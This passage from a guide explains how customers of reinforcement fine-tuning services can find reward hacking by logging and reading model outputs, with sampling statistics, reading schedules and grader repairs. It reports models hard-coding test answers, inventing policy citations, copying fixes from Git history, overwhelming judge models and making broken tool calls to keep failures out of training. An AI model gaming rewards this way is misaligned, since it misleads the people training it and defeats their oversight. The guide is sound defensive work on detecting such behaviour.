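The new term has no effect on training. But OpenAI reported each grader's average score separately, for both training rollouts and validation outputs, so the average for `numbered_clause` would have been the share of explanations that cited a numbered clause. The policy has no numbered clauses, so any average above zero would be a reason to worry. Microsoft's guide lists only the combined reward among its metrics, so a customer would need to run a short job to see whether the separate averages appear. This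 method only works for exploits that the customer has already thought of.

The last resort is to deploy a checkpoint and send it prompts. This works on any service that lets customers use their checkpoints. Customers can choose the prompts and generate as many outputs as they can afford. However, these are new outputs from one version of the model. They don't show which outputs the grader rewarded during training, so they are less helpful for finding out how an exploit began.

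### Whether the chain of thought is visible

The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI doesn't reveal o4-mini's raw chain of thought through its API, and its training metrics show only how many reasoning tokens the model used. Microsoft, which trains the same model, also reports only token counts.

As a result, much of the model's output can be missing. In OpenAI's example step, the model produced an average of about 3,376 tokens per training rollout, of which about 3,330 were reasoning. The answer therefore averaged fewer than 50 tokens, and a reader who saw only the answer would have seen between 1% and 2% of what the model wrote.

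The token counts are still worth watching. OpenAI notes that the average often changes drastically during training, which is a sign that the model is changing its behaviour in response to the reward. It may have learned a better way to reason, or it may have learned to answer without reasoning at all. The count can't show which has happened, so a sudden change is a good time to read some answers.

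Fireworks and Tinker train open models, which generally write their reasoning as ordinary text. Fireworks shows the complete generated output for each rollout, so it should include any reasoning. With Tinker, the customer's own code receives whatever the model generates. Length limits can cut reasoning off. Snowflake caps each output at 256 tokens, which is enough for a school maths problem but not for longer reasoning.

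Bedrock offers two open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, as well as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. AWS's overview doesn't specify whether the Lambda function receives the reasoning or just the answer. The easiest way to find out is to log a few responses from a very small job. Visible reasoning won't necessarily mention an exploit, but it is worth saving because the customer may be unable to recover it later.

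### What to save before training starts

Some of the most useful material is impossible or expensive to recreate once a job has finished or a provider has retired a model. Before starting, a customer should save:

- Several outputs from the untrained model for each validation prompt, with their scores. These show how the model behaved before it had any chance to learn an exploit.
- The exact training and validation files, with an identifier for every row.
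- A separate set of test prompts that the customer will not use for training or for adjusting the grader.
- The grader's full code and instructions, including the exact version of any language model it uses, and its scores for a few answers of known quality.
- The model version, the system prompt, the output format, the tool definitions and all the job settings. If a setting is on automatic, the customer should record the value that the service picks once the job begins.
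- One test record from the log, to prove that the complete output arrives and that the storage won't delete it after a few days.
- A list of the steps at which someone will read outputs, export them and, where possible, pause the job.
- The shutdown dates of the model being trained, the grader model and the product that stores the outputs. At OpenAI, these were three different dates.

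## How many outputs to read, and which ones

A customer who logs every rollout may have thousands of outputs but time to read only a few dozen. Reading ten outputs is enough to catch a trick the model uses on nearly every prompt, but will probably miss one it uses 1% of the time. Reading at random finds rare exploits slowly, so some of the time should go to outputs that already look suspicious.

### The chance of seeing an exploit

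The prevalence of an exploit, p, is the share of outputs in a defined set that contain it. The set might be all the rollouts from step 10. If a reader picks one of them at random, the chance that it doesn't contain the exploit is 1 − p. If the reader picks n outputs independently, the chance that none of them contains it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of seeing at least one example is therefore:

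chance of seeing the exploit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this chance to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

Fireworks AI is the only provider that tells customers how many outputs to read. It recommends inspecting 5 to 10 random rollouts every few epochs, to catch both grader bugs and reward hacking. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Prevalence | Chance with 5 outputs | Chance with 10 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
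|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

Reading ten rollouts is enough to catch a broken grader or an exploit that has already spread. In the early GPU kernel run described above, 82 of 250 kernels exploited the timer, so a random sample of ten would have included at least one of them 98% of the time. But if an exploit appears in only 5% of rollouts, a random sample of ten will more often than not contain no examples of it.

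"Every few epochs" is also a long time to wait. The same guide suggests starting with a single epoch to save money and adding more only if necessary, and a customer who did so would finish training before the first check was due. But Fireworks separately advises looking at a job within its first 15 to 30 minutes. Scheduling reading by training step makes more sense for short jobs.

An exploit that affects only 1% of outputs is worth attention because training can make it much more common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small models wrote programs to solve coding problems. In one version of the task, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. At first, clear hard-coding was much rarer than honest but incorrect programs that happened to pass those tests, but hard-coding eventually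 dominated training.

The detection formula also helps explain how training finds rare exploits. If the model uses an exploit 1% of the time, 16 rollouts on one prompt have a 15% chance of including it, and 64 rollouts have a 47% chance. Deng and colleagues found that hacking could take over earlier when they generated more rollouts per prompt, and they explain it the same way. A customer who raises the number of rollouts per prompt should therefore expect to read more outputs and to read them earlier in training.

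### What a clean sample can rule out

A reader who finds nothing wrong in 60 outputs can't conclude that the model has no exploits. The most that the reader can do is put a limit on how common an exploit might be. A prevalence is hard to reconcile with a clean sample if it would produce one less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives a simple approximation, the rule of three:

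highest plausible prevalence ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They advise using it for samples larger than 30. With 60 clean outputs the limit is about 5%, and with 300 it is 1%. With ten, the exact limit is 26%, so a customer who reads ten rollouts and finds nothing can't rule out an exploit in a quarter of the model's work.

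The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share, is misleading here. If you observe no exploits, the margin is zero, even though outputs you didn't read may contain some. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this method on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

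The recommended ways to calculate a range for the true share are a Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, and standard statistics software can calculate either. For example, if a reader finds invented clauses in three of 60 questionnaire answers, the observed share is 5%. The usual method gives a range from −0.5% to 10.5%, but a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%. Because that range extends above 10%, a customer who hoped to keep invented clauses below 10% could not yet be confident of doing so.

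### Allowing for what the reader misses

These figures assume that the reader recognises every exploit on the page. Reader sensitivity, s, is the probability that a reader recognises an exploit in an output that contains it. An output then leads to a discovery only if it contains the exploit and the reader also spots it, so p becomes ps in the formula:

chance of finding the exploit = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

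If a reader recognizes an exploit only half the time (s = 0.5), an exploit in 5% of outputs is as hard to find as one in 2.5% of outputs would be for a perfect reader. The number of outputs needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one example rises from 59 to 119. The rule-of-three upper limit on prevalence after n clean outputs also doubles, from 3/n to 3/(ns), so 60 clean outputs rule out only a prevalence above 10%.

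Nobody knows s in advance. A customer can estimate it roughly by adding outputs that contain known exploits to the reader's batch and counting how many the reader catches. The customer learns little from this about kinds of exploit that nobody thought to plant, and some kinds are hard for even careful readers to spot.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent, but they often have a common cause. Suppose half of a company's readers know that the Copernicus security policy has no numbered clauses and catch every invented clause, while the other half don't know this and catch none. Average sensitivity is 0.5, but if the company gives all 119 outputs to one reader chosen at random, the chance of finding the exploit can't exceed 50%. It would do better to split the outputs between two readers with different backgrounds, or to have the reader keep the policy open while reading.

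### Several outputs from one prompt

The formula requires independent outputs, but rollouts on the same prompt are not independent. A prompt with an obvious loophole may produce the exploit in nearly every rollout, while other prompts never produce it. A reader who has read two or three rollouts on a prompt therefore learns little from a fourth.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, applies it to model evaluation under the name that the statistician Kish gave it, the design effect:

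design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outputs on the same prompt, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent outputs.

Suppose a reader samples 60 outputs, six from each of 10 prompts, and the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4, so the 60 outputs count as about 15. The chance of seeing a 5% exploit falls from 95% to roughly 54%. The 54% is approximate because the design effect strictly describes the precision of an average. If the exploit occurs on 5% of prompts and in every rollout on those prompts, the sample is equivalent to ten independent draws, and the chance is 40%.

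The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, and the real value will vary by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of clustering on tests of ordinary accuracy. On a maths test with each problem in ten languages, allowing for clustering made the standard error 1.9 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it made the standard error three times as large, so the sample was worth about a ninth of its apparent size.

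Reading one output from each of 60 prompts avoids this problem. In a worked example, Miller shows that adding a second answer to every question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. In the same example, extra answers can never reduce the variance by more than two-thirds. Correcting for clustering afterwards is a poor substitute because the corrections become unreliable with few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters.

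Prompts can form clusters too. If the customer wrote 40 of the 60 prompts from one template, or took those 40 from one document, the 40 may share a loophole. Choosing some outputs from every template or document reduces this problem.

### The size of a real job

These samples are small compared with the number of rollouts in a real job. In OpenAI's example, one step produced about 500 training rollouts and only 20 validation outputs. A reader would have to read 59 of the 500 rollouts, or about 12%, to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 5% of them.

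Even if someone reads all 20 validation outputs, they are too few to detect uncommon exploits reliably. An exploit that occurs in 5% of outputs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once among the 20, and one that occurs in 1% has an 18% chance. If all 20 are clean, the exact 95% upper limit on prevalence is still 14%. Three consecutive validation runs would supply 60 outputs, but they would come from the same 20 prompts and from a model that changed between runs.

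On a service that displays only validation outputs, the customer should build a validation set with reading in mind. Sixty varied prompts would be a reasonable minimum, and OpenAI accepted up to 1,000. More prompts make each validation run slower, but the customer can partly compensate by validating less often in the first few steps.

Training can reinforce an exploit that someone reading a small sample is likely to miss. If a step has 500 rollouts and 1% contain an exploit, the grader scores about five exploits, and the update can reinforce all of them. Someone who reads ten of those rollouts has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

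Reading speed limits how many outputs a person can review. AI Evals FAQ's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change, or 36 to 90 seconds each. At that pace, 60 outputs take 36 to 90 minutes, during which OpenAI's example job would advance three to seven steps. Short questionnaire answers might take less time, while code or a long record of tool calls will take much more.

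### Outputs that deserve a closer look

Because random reading is so slow, it helps to start with the highest-scoring outputs. Exploits are most likely to appear there, since they spread by earning reward. If many outputs share the top score, the reader can choose among them at random. Reading the lowest-scoring rollout on the same prompt also helps, because the difference between the two shows what the grader rewards. In the questionnaire, the high-scoring output might cite clause 4.2 while the low-scoring one gives the same answer without a citation.

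Some exploits never earn the highest scores but still raise the score, for example from 0 to 0.6, on a prompt that the model can't answer properly. A customer can find these by tracking the average reward for each prompt and reading the outputs wherever it suddenly rises, especially on difficult prompts. Deng and colleagues suggest that hacking competes with fewer correct answers on difficult prompts. The example they rank as most likely to spread hacking to other prompts is a program for a grid-colouring problem. It returns memorised answers for three grids and 0 for every other grid.

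Disagreement between graders is another good signal. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded each response twice every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger model from a different family. To track reward hacking across the run, it measured how far the training judge overrated the responses and the share of criteria it credited when the stronger judge did not. A customer could grade logged outputs the same way and read the ones with the largest gaps. The stronger judge isn't always right, and an exploit that fools both judges will leave no gap.

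Customers with a combined grader can look for disagreement between its component scores without paying for a second model. In the questionnaire, an output is suspicious if its explanation scores 1.0 but its `compliant` label is wrong, because a good explanation should usually lead to the right label. This check requires the separate scores for each output, which only some services provide.

Unusual form is the easiest signal to automate. A short program can pick out the longest and shortest answers, phrases that have recently become common, near-identical answers to different prompts, and rollouts with an odd number of tool calls. Many of these outputs will be fine. Husain and Shankar (2025) warn in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. Rollouts that failed or that the service discarded also belong in this group.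 Cursor's coding model learned to make broken tool calls because those calls kept its failures out of training, and anyone who read only high-scoring outputs would have missed them.

### Why some of the sample must be random

Targeted reading finds only the kinds of exploit that the targeting picks up. Husain and Shankar, who teach people how to evaluate AI applications, make this point about software that flags likely failures, which favours the kinds of problem it can already detect. They recommend including some random examples in every batch so that the reader has a chance to notice problems that none of the signals pick up.

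*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures reward hacking by coding agents, shows what can happen without a random sample. The researchers manually reviewed every solution that a language model or an automated test had flagged, and assumed that the rest were honest. They found some subtle cases this way, including three in which Claude Code used a shortcut that passed even the hidden tests because those tests covered too few situations. But they can't know how many similar cases went unflagged. If they had also read 60 unflagged solutions chosen at random and found no reward hacking, they could have put the rate among unflagged solutions below about 5%.

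The random part also lets customers estimate how common an exploit is. They need this estimate to judge how serious the exploit is and whether it is spreading. They can't get it by simply combining the two parts of the sample.

Suppose a step produces 500 rollouts. A reader goes through all 50 in the top-scoring tenth and finds 10 exploits. The reader then picks 50 at random from the other 450 and finds one. That makes 11 exploits in 100 outputs, but the prevalence isn't 11%, because the top-scoring tenth supplied half the sample. Each group should count in proportion to its share of the rollouts:

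prevalence = 0.1 × 10/50 + 0.9 × 1/50 = 0.020 + 0.018 = 3.8%

Each output from the larger group stands for nine rollouts, so the one exploit found there counts as nine. Adding the other ten gives an estimated 19 exploits in 500 rollouts.

Almost half of this estimate depends on a single output. The Wilson interval for 1 in 50 is 0.4% to 10.5%, so the overall prevalence could be between about 2% and 11%. Since the reader has already read the whole top-scoring tenth, the only way to narrow the range is to read more of the other outputs.

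The 20% figure for the top-scoring tenth is useful in itself because a rise in it can be an early warning of hacking, though it does not show how common the exploit is across all the model's outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also measures how common an exploit is among high-scoring outputs, and uses this to identify when hacking began.

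Weighting works only if the customer knows how likely each output was to enter the sample. The top-scoring tenth is a defined group, so its weight is easy to calculate. Outputs that someone picked because they looked odd have no such weight, so the customer should leave them out of the estimate. A spreadsheet column that records why each output is in the sample prevents most mistakes.

### A reading schedule

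Exploits do not appear at a fixed step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments with deliberately biased graders in which hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature the grader favoured. In the questionnaire, good explanations already refer to the policy, so the model might soon learn to raise its reward by making that reference more precise. On one maths dataset in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, more than 90% of outputs showed hacking by about step 20.

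Earlier runs give only a rough idea of when reward hacking will begin. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts contain an exploit, and they found that it varied between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five more with the same settings, their average error was 24%. The model's initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset either, so finding few or no exploits at the start is no reason to delay reading outputs. Their models were small and wrote only code, but it would be rash to assume that a larger model on another task is more predictable.

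An exploit can spread quickly once it appears. In nearly all the biased-grader runs where hacking began, its prevalence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Frequent small samples are therefore better than one large sample at the end. Sampling should be most frequent in the middle of the run, when an exploit is most likely to be present but not yet dominant.

The following schedule would suit a 20-step job like OpenAI's example, with about 500 rollouts per step:

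| Stage | When to read | Random outputs | Targeted outputs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Before training | 60 | 0 | Faults the model already has |
| Early | Step 1 | 0 | 10 highest-scoring, 10 lowest-scoring | Grader bugs and unfair scores |
| Middle | Steps 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 | 10 each time | 10 each time | New habits that earn reward |
| Late | The checkpoint the customer may deploy | 60 | 20 | Remaining exploits, memorised answers, lack of variety |

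The questions for each stage largely follow Fireworks AI's advice, and the numbers come from the formulas above. Microsoft recommends a baseline of 10 to 100 examples, so 60 is within its range. The full schedule of 260 outputs would take between two and a half and six and a half hours to read at the speed given earlier. The 50 random outputs, read in five rounds of ten, give a 92% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 5% of outputs throughout, provided each round uses new prompts.

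For an exploit that is growing, the targeted outputs make more difference. Suppose its prevalence rises from 1% at step 6 to 25% at step 12, and that up to step 10 it is five times as common among the highest-scoring outputs as it is overall. A reader who recognises every example would have these chances of having found it:

| Step | Overall prevalence | Found so far with 10 random outputs per reading | Found so far with 10 high-scoring outputs per reading |
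|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 8 | 3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 77% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 25% | 99% | Over 99% |

Someone reading the high-scoring outputs would probably find the exploit by step 8, when 3% of rollouts contain it. Someone reading only random outputs would not have a better-than-even chance of finding it until step 10. If the exploit were no more common among high scorers than elsewhere, the two columns would be identical, and the only drawback of targeting high scorers would be losing the information about prevalence that random outputs provide.

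The customer should also read outputs outside the schedule when a measure such as the reward, answer length or number of reasoning tokens changes abruptly. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, hacking took over sooner when easy prompts came first than under many other orderings, so a customer who orders prompts this way should read more once the difficult ones begin.

A reader who finds an exploit at step 14 but saw none at step 6 can read outputs from step 10 next, and then from step 8 or 12. This halving search finds where the exploit began with far less reading than checking every step in order. The automated detector in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* searches similarly, and its best version missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps across six runs. Searching with small samples tends to place the start too late,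 because ten outputs from step 10 are likely to all be clean even if 5% of rollouts already contain the exploit. Once the reader knows what the exploit looks like, they can often search the whole log for it instead.

The readers also have to keep up with training, or the last good checkpoint may disappear. If the customer can't pause the job, it may be best to read the ten high-scoring outputs first and the random ones when there is time.

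### When to stop reading

The numbers in the schedule are starting points, and a reader who is still finding new problems should keep reading. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends continuing until new examples stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the definitions of existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation.

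Under the rule of three, if the last k random outputs contained no new kind of failure, the kinds the reader has yet to see probably affect fewer than 3/k of outputs in total. That limit is about 10% after a run of 30 such outputs and about 5% after a run of 60. The true confidence is somewhat below the rule's usual 95%, because a reader who keeps going until such a run occurs has many chances to get a lucky one. The limit also depends on the reader recognising failures.

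A reasonable rule for each checkpoint is to stop once the reader has finished the planned sample and found nothing new in the last 30 random outputs. In the middle of a run, when each reading includes only ten random outputs, those 30 can span three readings. The count should restart if the customer changes the grader or the prompts. The reader can stop much sooner if the same serious exploit keeps appearing. If it appears in three of the first ten outputs, the customer already has enough evidence to intervene and can work out its exact prevalence later.

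Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 traces, where a trace is the complete record of one user's session with an application. The formula supports this advice. A sample of 100 independent random outputs has a 99% chance of including a failure that occurs in 5% of outputs and an 87% chance of including one that occurs in 2%, but only a 63% chance for one that occurs in 1%. Even if all 100 outputs are clean, a failure could still occur in about 3% of outputs.

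However, their 100 traces are not a random sample, and one person may not read them all. They suggest choosing a varied set with the help of a coding agent and reading at least the first 30 by hand. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar (2025) therefore call 100 a "useful guardrail" in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. Thirty independent outputs have a 79% chance of including a failure that occurs in 5% of outputs, but only a 26% chance of including one that occurs in 1%. If the agent searches only for failures like the ones in the first 30, it is unlikely to find the kinds those 30 missed.

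Their advice is also for applications already in use, where the model changes only when someone updates it. During training, the model changes at every step, so 100 outputs from step 4 don't guarantee how the model will behave at step 14. The advice fits best at the end of the run, when the customer has chosen a checkpoint and can read 100 outputs from that fixed model.

Less reading is needed after deployment. The AI Evals FAQ entry *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week between full reviews, concentrating on outliers such as unusually long conversations and sessions with several retries. New applications need a full analysis every week until their failures follow a stable pattern. The first few weeks matter most for a model that has just been through reinforcement fine-tuning, because users will send it prompts that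 nobody included in the training or validation files.

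## Judging an output and acting on what is found

A reader should decide whether an output does the task before looking at its reward, because a high score can make a doubtful answer look better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that prompts, outputs and the grader's labels cannot reveal reward hacking by themselves, however complete the log is. A reader who defers to the reward adds no information to the log, and so cannot help detect reward hacking.

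### Reading one output

The procedure has four steps:

1. Read the prompt and any source material, and decide roughly what a good answer would contain.
2. Read the output and check whatever can be checked. This could mean opening a cited clause, running the code or replaying a tool call.
3. Write down a verdict and the evidence for it, without looking at the reward or the reference answer.
4. Reveal both, and explain any gap between the verdict and the reward.

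Fireworks shows the score in the same table as the output, so a customer may need to export the rollouts and hide that column.

Suppose the questionnaire answer claiming that clause 4.2 requires multi-factor authentication for all staff comes from step 10. The reader searches the policy and finds one relevant line, "Role-based authentication with multi-factor security", under an unnumbered heading. The policy doesn't mention "all staff". The reader might also doubt the "yes", because the policy doesn't say that Copernicus enforces multi-factor authentication for its own employees.

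The reader marks the output as bad and then reveals the reward, which is 1.0. If the grader had applied its rule against invented details, the total would have been 0.5.

The grader's instructions may be part of the reason. OpenAI includes a sample answer claiming that Copernicus encrypts data in transit, which the policy doesn't mention, and scores it 0.5, although the instructions elsewhere give no marks for invented claims. This inconsistency doesn't explain a score of 1.0, but it is an obvious thing to fix. OpenAI's model graders also return the reasoning behind each score, and its endpoint for testing graders returns separate component scores and error flags.

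Looking up the clause matters because citations impress people too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators found chatbot answers with several references more credible, and scored some answers positively despite mediocre references.

The reference answer can also be wrong. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write and repair grading rubrics for spreadsheet tasks. AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs and found that the benchmark's reference workbook was wrong in 11 cases.

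### Recording the verdict

A short record lets someone else check the verdict later:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Do you enforce multi-factor authentication internally? |
| Step | 10 |
| Verdict | Bad |
| Reward | 1.0 (label 1, explanation 1.0) |
| Evidence | The policy has no numbered clauses and doesn't mention "all staff" |
| Suspected exploit | Inventing a citation to make the explanation look precise |
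| Confidence | High that the clause is invented, low that the model has learned to do this |

The reader fills in the reward last. In the confidence entry, the reader separates the claim that a clause was invented from the claim that the model is exploiting the reward, because one invented clause could be an ordinary mistake. Invented clauses become evidence of an exploit when they keep recurring and earning extra reward.

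Notes should be free-form at first, since a fixed list of faults encourages the reader to look only for those. The reader can group the notes into categories afterwards. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, analysed their interviews in a similar way, using open and axial coding. They labelled individual sentences, grouped the labels into themes for each participant, and then merged the themes across participants.

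For the questionnaire, the notes might include "cites clause 4.2", "refers to a 2023 revision", "says audits are annual, policy silent" and "gives no reason". The first two belong together as invented sources, the third is an unsupported claim, and the fourth is a missing reason. Separating invented sources from unsupported claims is useful because a program can check whether a clause exists, but someone usually has to read the policy to check a claim.

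Sorting outputs by score is quick, but the grader's errors carry over into the categories. In its medical tutorial, OpenAI divided the original model's mistakes by score into formatting differences (0.8 and above), partial matches and completely wrong answers. One of the "mistakes" was "gallstone ileus", which lost marks because the reference spelled it "gall stone ileus".

### Lenient and harsh grading

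Once a batch has verdicts, the reader can compare them with the rewards. Suppose the reader judges 60 random questionnaire outputs and counts a reward of 0.8 or more as high:

| Reader's verdict | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 38 (agreement) | 4 (harsh grading) |
| Bad | 9 (lenient grading) | 9 (agreement) |

Shankar and colleagues use two measures that can be calculated from this table. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the grader marks as failing, here 9 of 18, or 50%. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it marks as failing, here 4 of 42, or about 10%. Improving one often makes the other worse. In their tests on product descriptions, automatically selected checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. On a medical task, the false failure rate was only 10%, but coverage was 33%.

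Lenient grading is usually the more urgent problem, because training can reinforce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a small model with deliberately weakened graders while an exact checker scored every rollout. One over-lenient grader reduced the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and another did more damage. Leniency isn't always this harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, includes a case in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on held-out problems.

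The table misses some ranking errors. The vague but honest explanation and the one with the invented clause both count as having a high reward, although training favours the second. For each bad output with a high reward, the reader should therefore compare its score with that of a good rollout on the same prompt.

### Why criteria change, and what to judge again

Few readers can write down everything they want from a model before they have seen its outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners write checks for the outputs of a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift.

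Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their previous grades.

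More time might not have settled the criteria, because they depended on the outputs people happened to see. This is a particular problem in reinforcement fine-tuning, where training keeps changing the outputs.

Later work suggests that comparing outputs helps people find missing criteria. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update if someone edits the sheet. Both get the same score under a rubric that requires only correct totals, and the missing criterion is easy to overlook until you see the two side by side. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that also compares groups of outputs with different scores to find the criteria that separate them.

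Looking at the grader's scores can also help. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive after comparing their own judgements with those of an automated judge. This is a good reason to reveal the reward after the reader has recorded a verdict.

When a criterion changes, the reader has to judge earlier outputs again. Suppose they first check only whether an explanation agrees with the policy, then add a rule after step 10 that every cited source must exist. Some outputs from step 6 may also have cited invented clauses and passed under the old rule. If the reader compares the old verdicts with the new ones, the fault will seem to begin at step 10, even though only the criteria changed.

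When the criteria change, the reader doesn't need to judge every output again. Recording the version of the criteria with each verdict shows which verdicts are out of date, and if the new rule is about citations, a search for citations finds the outputs it could affect. Mixing about ten old outputs into each new batch, without their earlier verdicts, helps show whether the reader's standards have shifted without their noticing. Experience alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* became more familiar with the criteria over the first two rounds, but not necessarily better at applying them.

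*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of drift that nobody has yet validated. Drift is one minus the correlation between the original scores for a fixed set of responses and the scores from grading them again. The measure is meant for rubrics used in training, but a grader that hasn't changed should give the same responses much the same scores, whatever the model has learned. It may be more useful for detecting drift in human readers' scores.

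### Telling an exploit from a valid surprise

An unusual output with a high reward may simply be a good answer that nobody expected. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) suggests removing the suspected loophole and checking whether the output still succeeds. When a prompt leaked the answer as a hint, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one to see whether the model failed. When the grader had a flaw, they rescored the responses with a grader that didn't have it.

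The clause 4.2 explanation fails this test because a grader that checked the citation would reject it. Suppose instead that the model begins to answer in short sentences that closely follow the policy's wording. There is nothing to fix if those sentences are true, relevant and still score well under a stricter grader, even though the style might look tailored to the original grader.

An unexpected but valid answer can also get a low reward. A model that answers "needs review" to the authentication question loses the whole label score, although the policy arguably supports that answer. The customer should ask whoever owns the policy before treating the answer as an error.

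Whether an output is acceptable sometimes depends on the purpose of the task. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models in coding environments found existing fixes in the project's Git history and copied them. A programmer might sensibly do the same at work, but the models were supposed to write the fixes themselves. If the instructions don't make that requirement clear, the customer should add it to both the prompt and the grader.

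### Confirming the exploit and pausing the run

The next step is to reproduce the exploit on fresh prompts. For the questionnaire, the customer could write new questions about data retention or the bug bounty programme and see whether the model invents clauses there too.

They can also test the grader directly. Adding a false clause number to an honest explanation should lower its score, and deleting the clause from the suspicious one should raise it. If the scores move the other way, the grader is rewarding the invention. Model graders can be inconsistent, so it helps to score each version several times. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the researchers altered correct actions in ways they knew would preserve or spoil the result, then checked whether the grader judged the altered versions correctly.

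The customer then needs a fresh random sample, large enough to estimate the exploit's prevalence.

If pausing is easy and reversible, the customer should pause as soon as the exploit reproduces and estimate its prevalence afterwards, because each further training step may reinforce the exploit or displace a good checkpoint. On Fireworks, where a cancelled job can't resume, it may be worth making a quick estimate before cancelling, unless the exploit is already obvious.

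### Repairing the grader

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between a flawed reward and an environment that leaves a way around the task. The two overlap but usually need different repairs. The models in *Maco-RL* were copying answers available in the environment, so the researchers removed the Git history, build files and duplicate source code that revealed them. They also protected the test files from changes. In *Gaia2*, by contrast, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge. Adding a general check on style solved the problem.

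The questionnaire needs both kinds of repair. The customer could change the score of the misleading sample answer from 0.5 to 0 and add another sample that cites an invented clause. The customer should also put the policy in every training prompt, so the model can use the real text instead of guessing.

An overly narrow repair may only change the exploit's appearance. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports simulations in which new rules repeatedly closed loopholes that models had found. Many of the rules targeted the visible wording, and the models complied with them while keeping the same exploit. If the questionnaire grader penalised the word "clause", the model might cite "section 4.2" instead. A better rule would require each explanation to quote the sentence it relies on, so that a Python grader could confirm that the sentence is in the policy. The model grader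 would still have to check that the quotation is relevant.

The customer can test the repair by rescoring saved outputs. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the grader. In the questionnaire, the score for the invented clause should fall from 1.0 to 0.5, while the score for the honest explanation stays at 0.875. OpenAI recommends adding newly discovered edge cases to a permanent test set for the grader. If the prompts have changed, the customer also needs some new outputs.

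The reader's verdicts are essential. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made language-model judges agree more with each other but not with people. Some of the judged outputs should also be kept out of the repair's design so that they can test it fairly. Of the 19 repairs audited for Hasanbeig and colleagues, four made the rubric worse, for example by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Their finished rubrics still passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, while simpler ones passed 42.6%.

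### Restarting from a clean model

After the grader is repaired, the safest course is to restart from a checkpoint that predates the exploit. Resuming a paused job would continue training a model that has already learned the exploit. If no checkpoint is clearly free of it, the customer can go back to the original model, as OpenAI did after its model's medical answers became padded.

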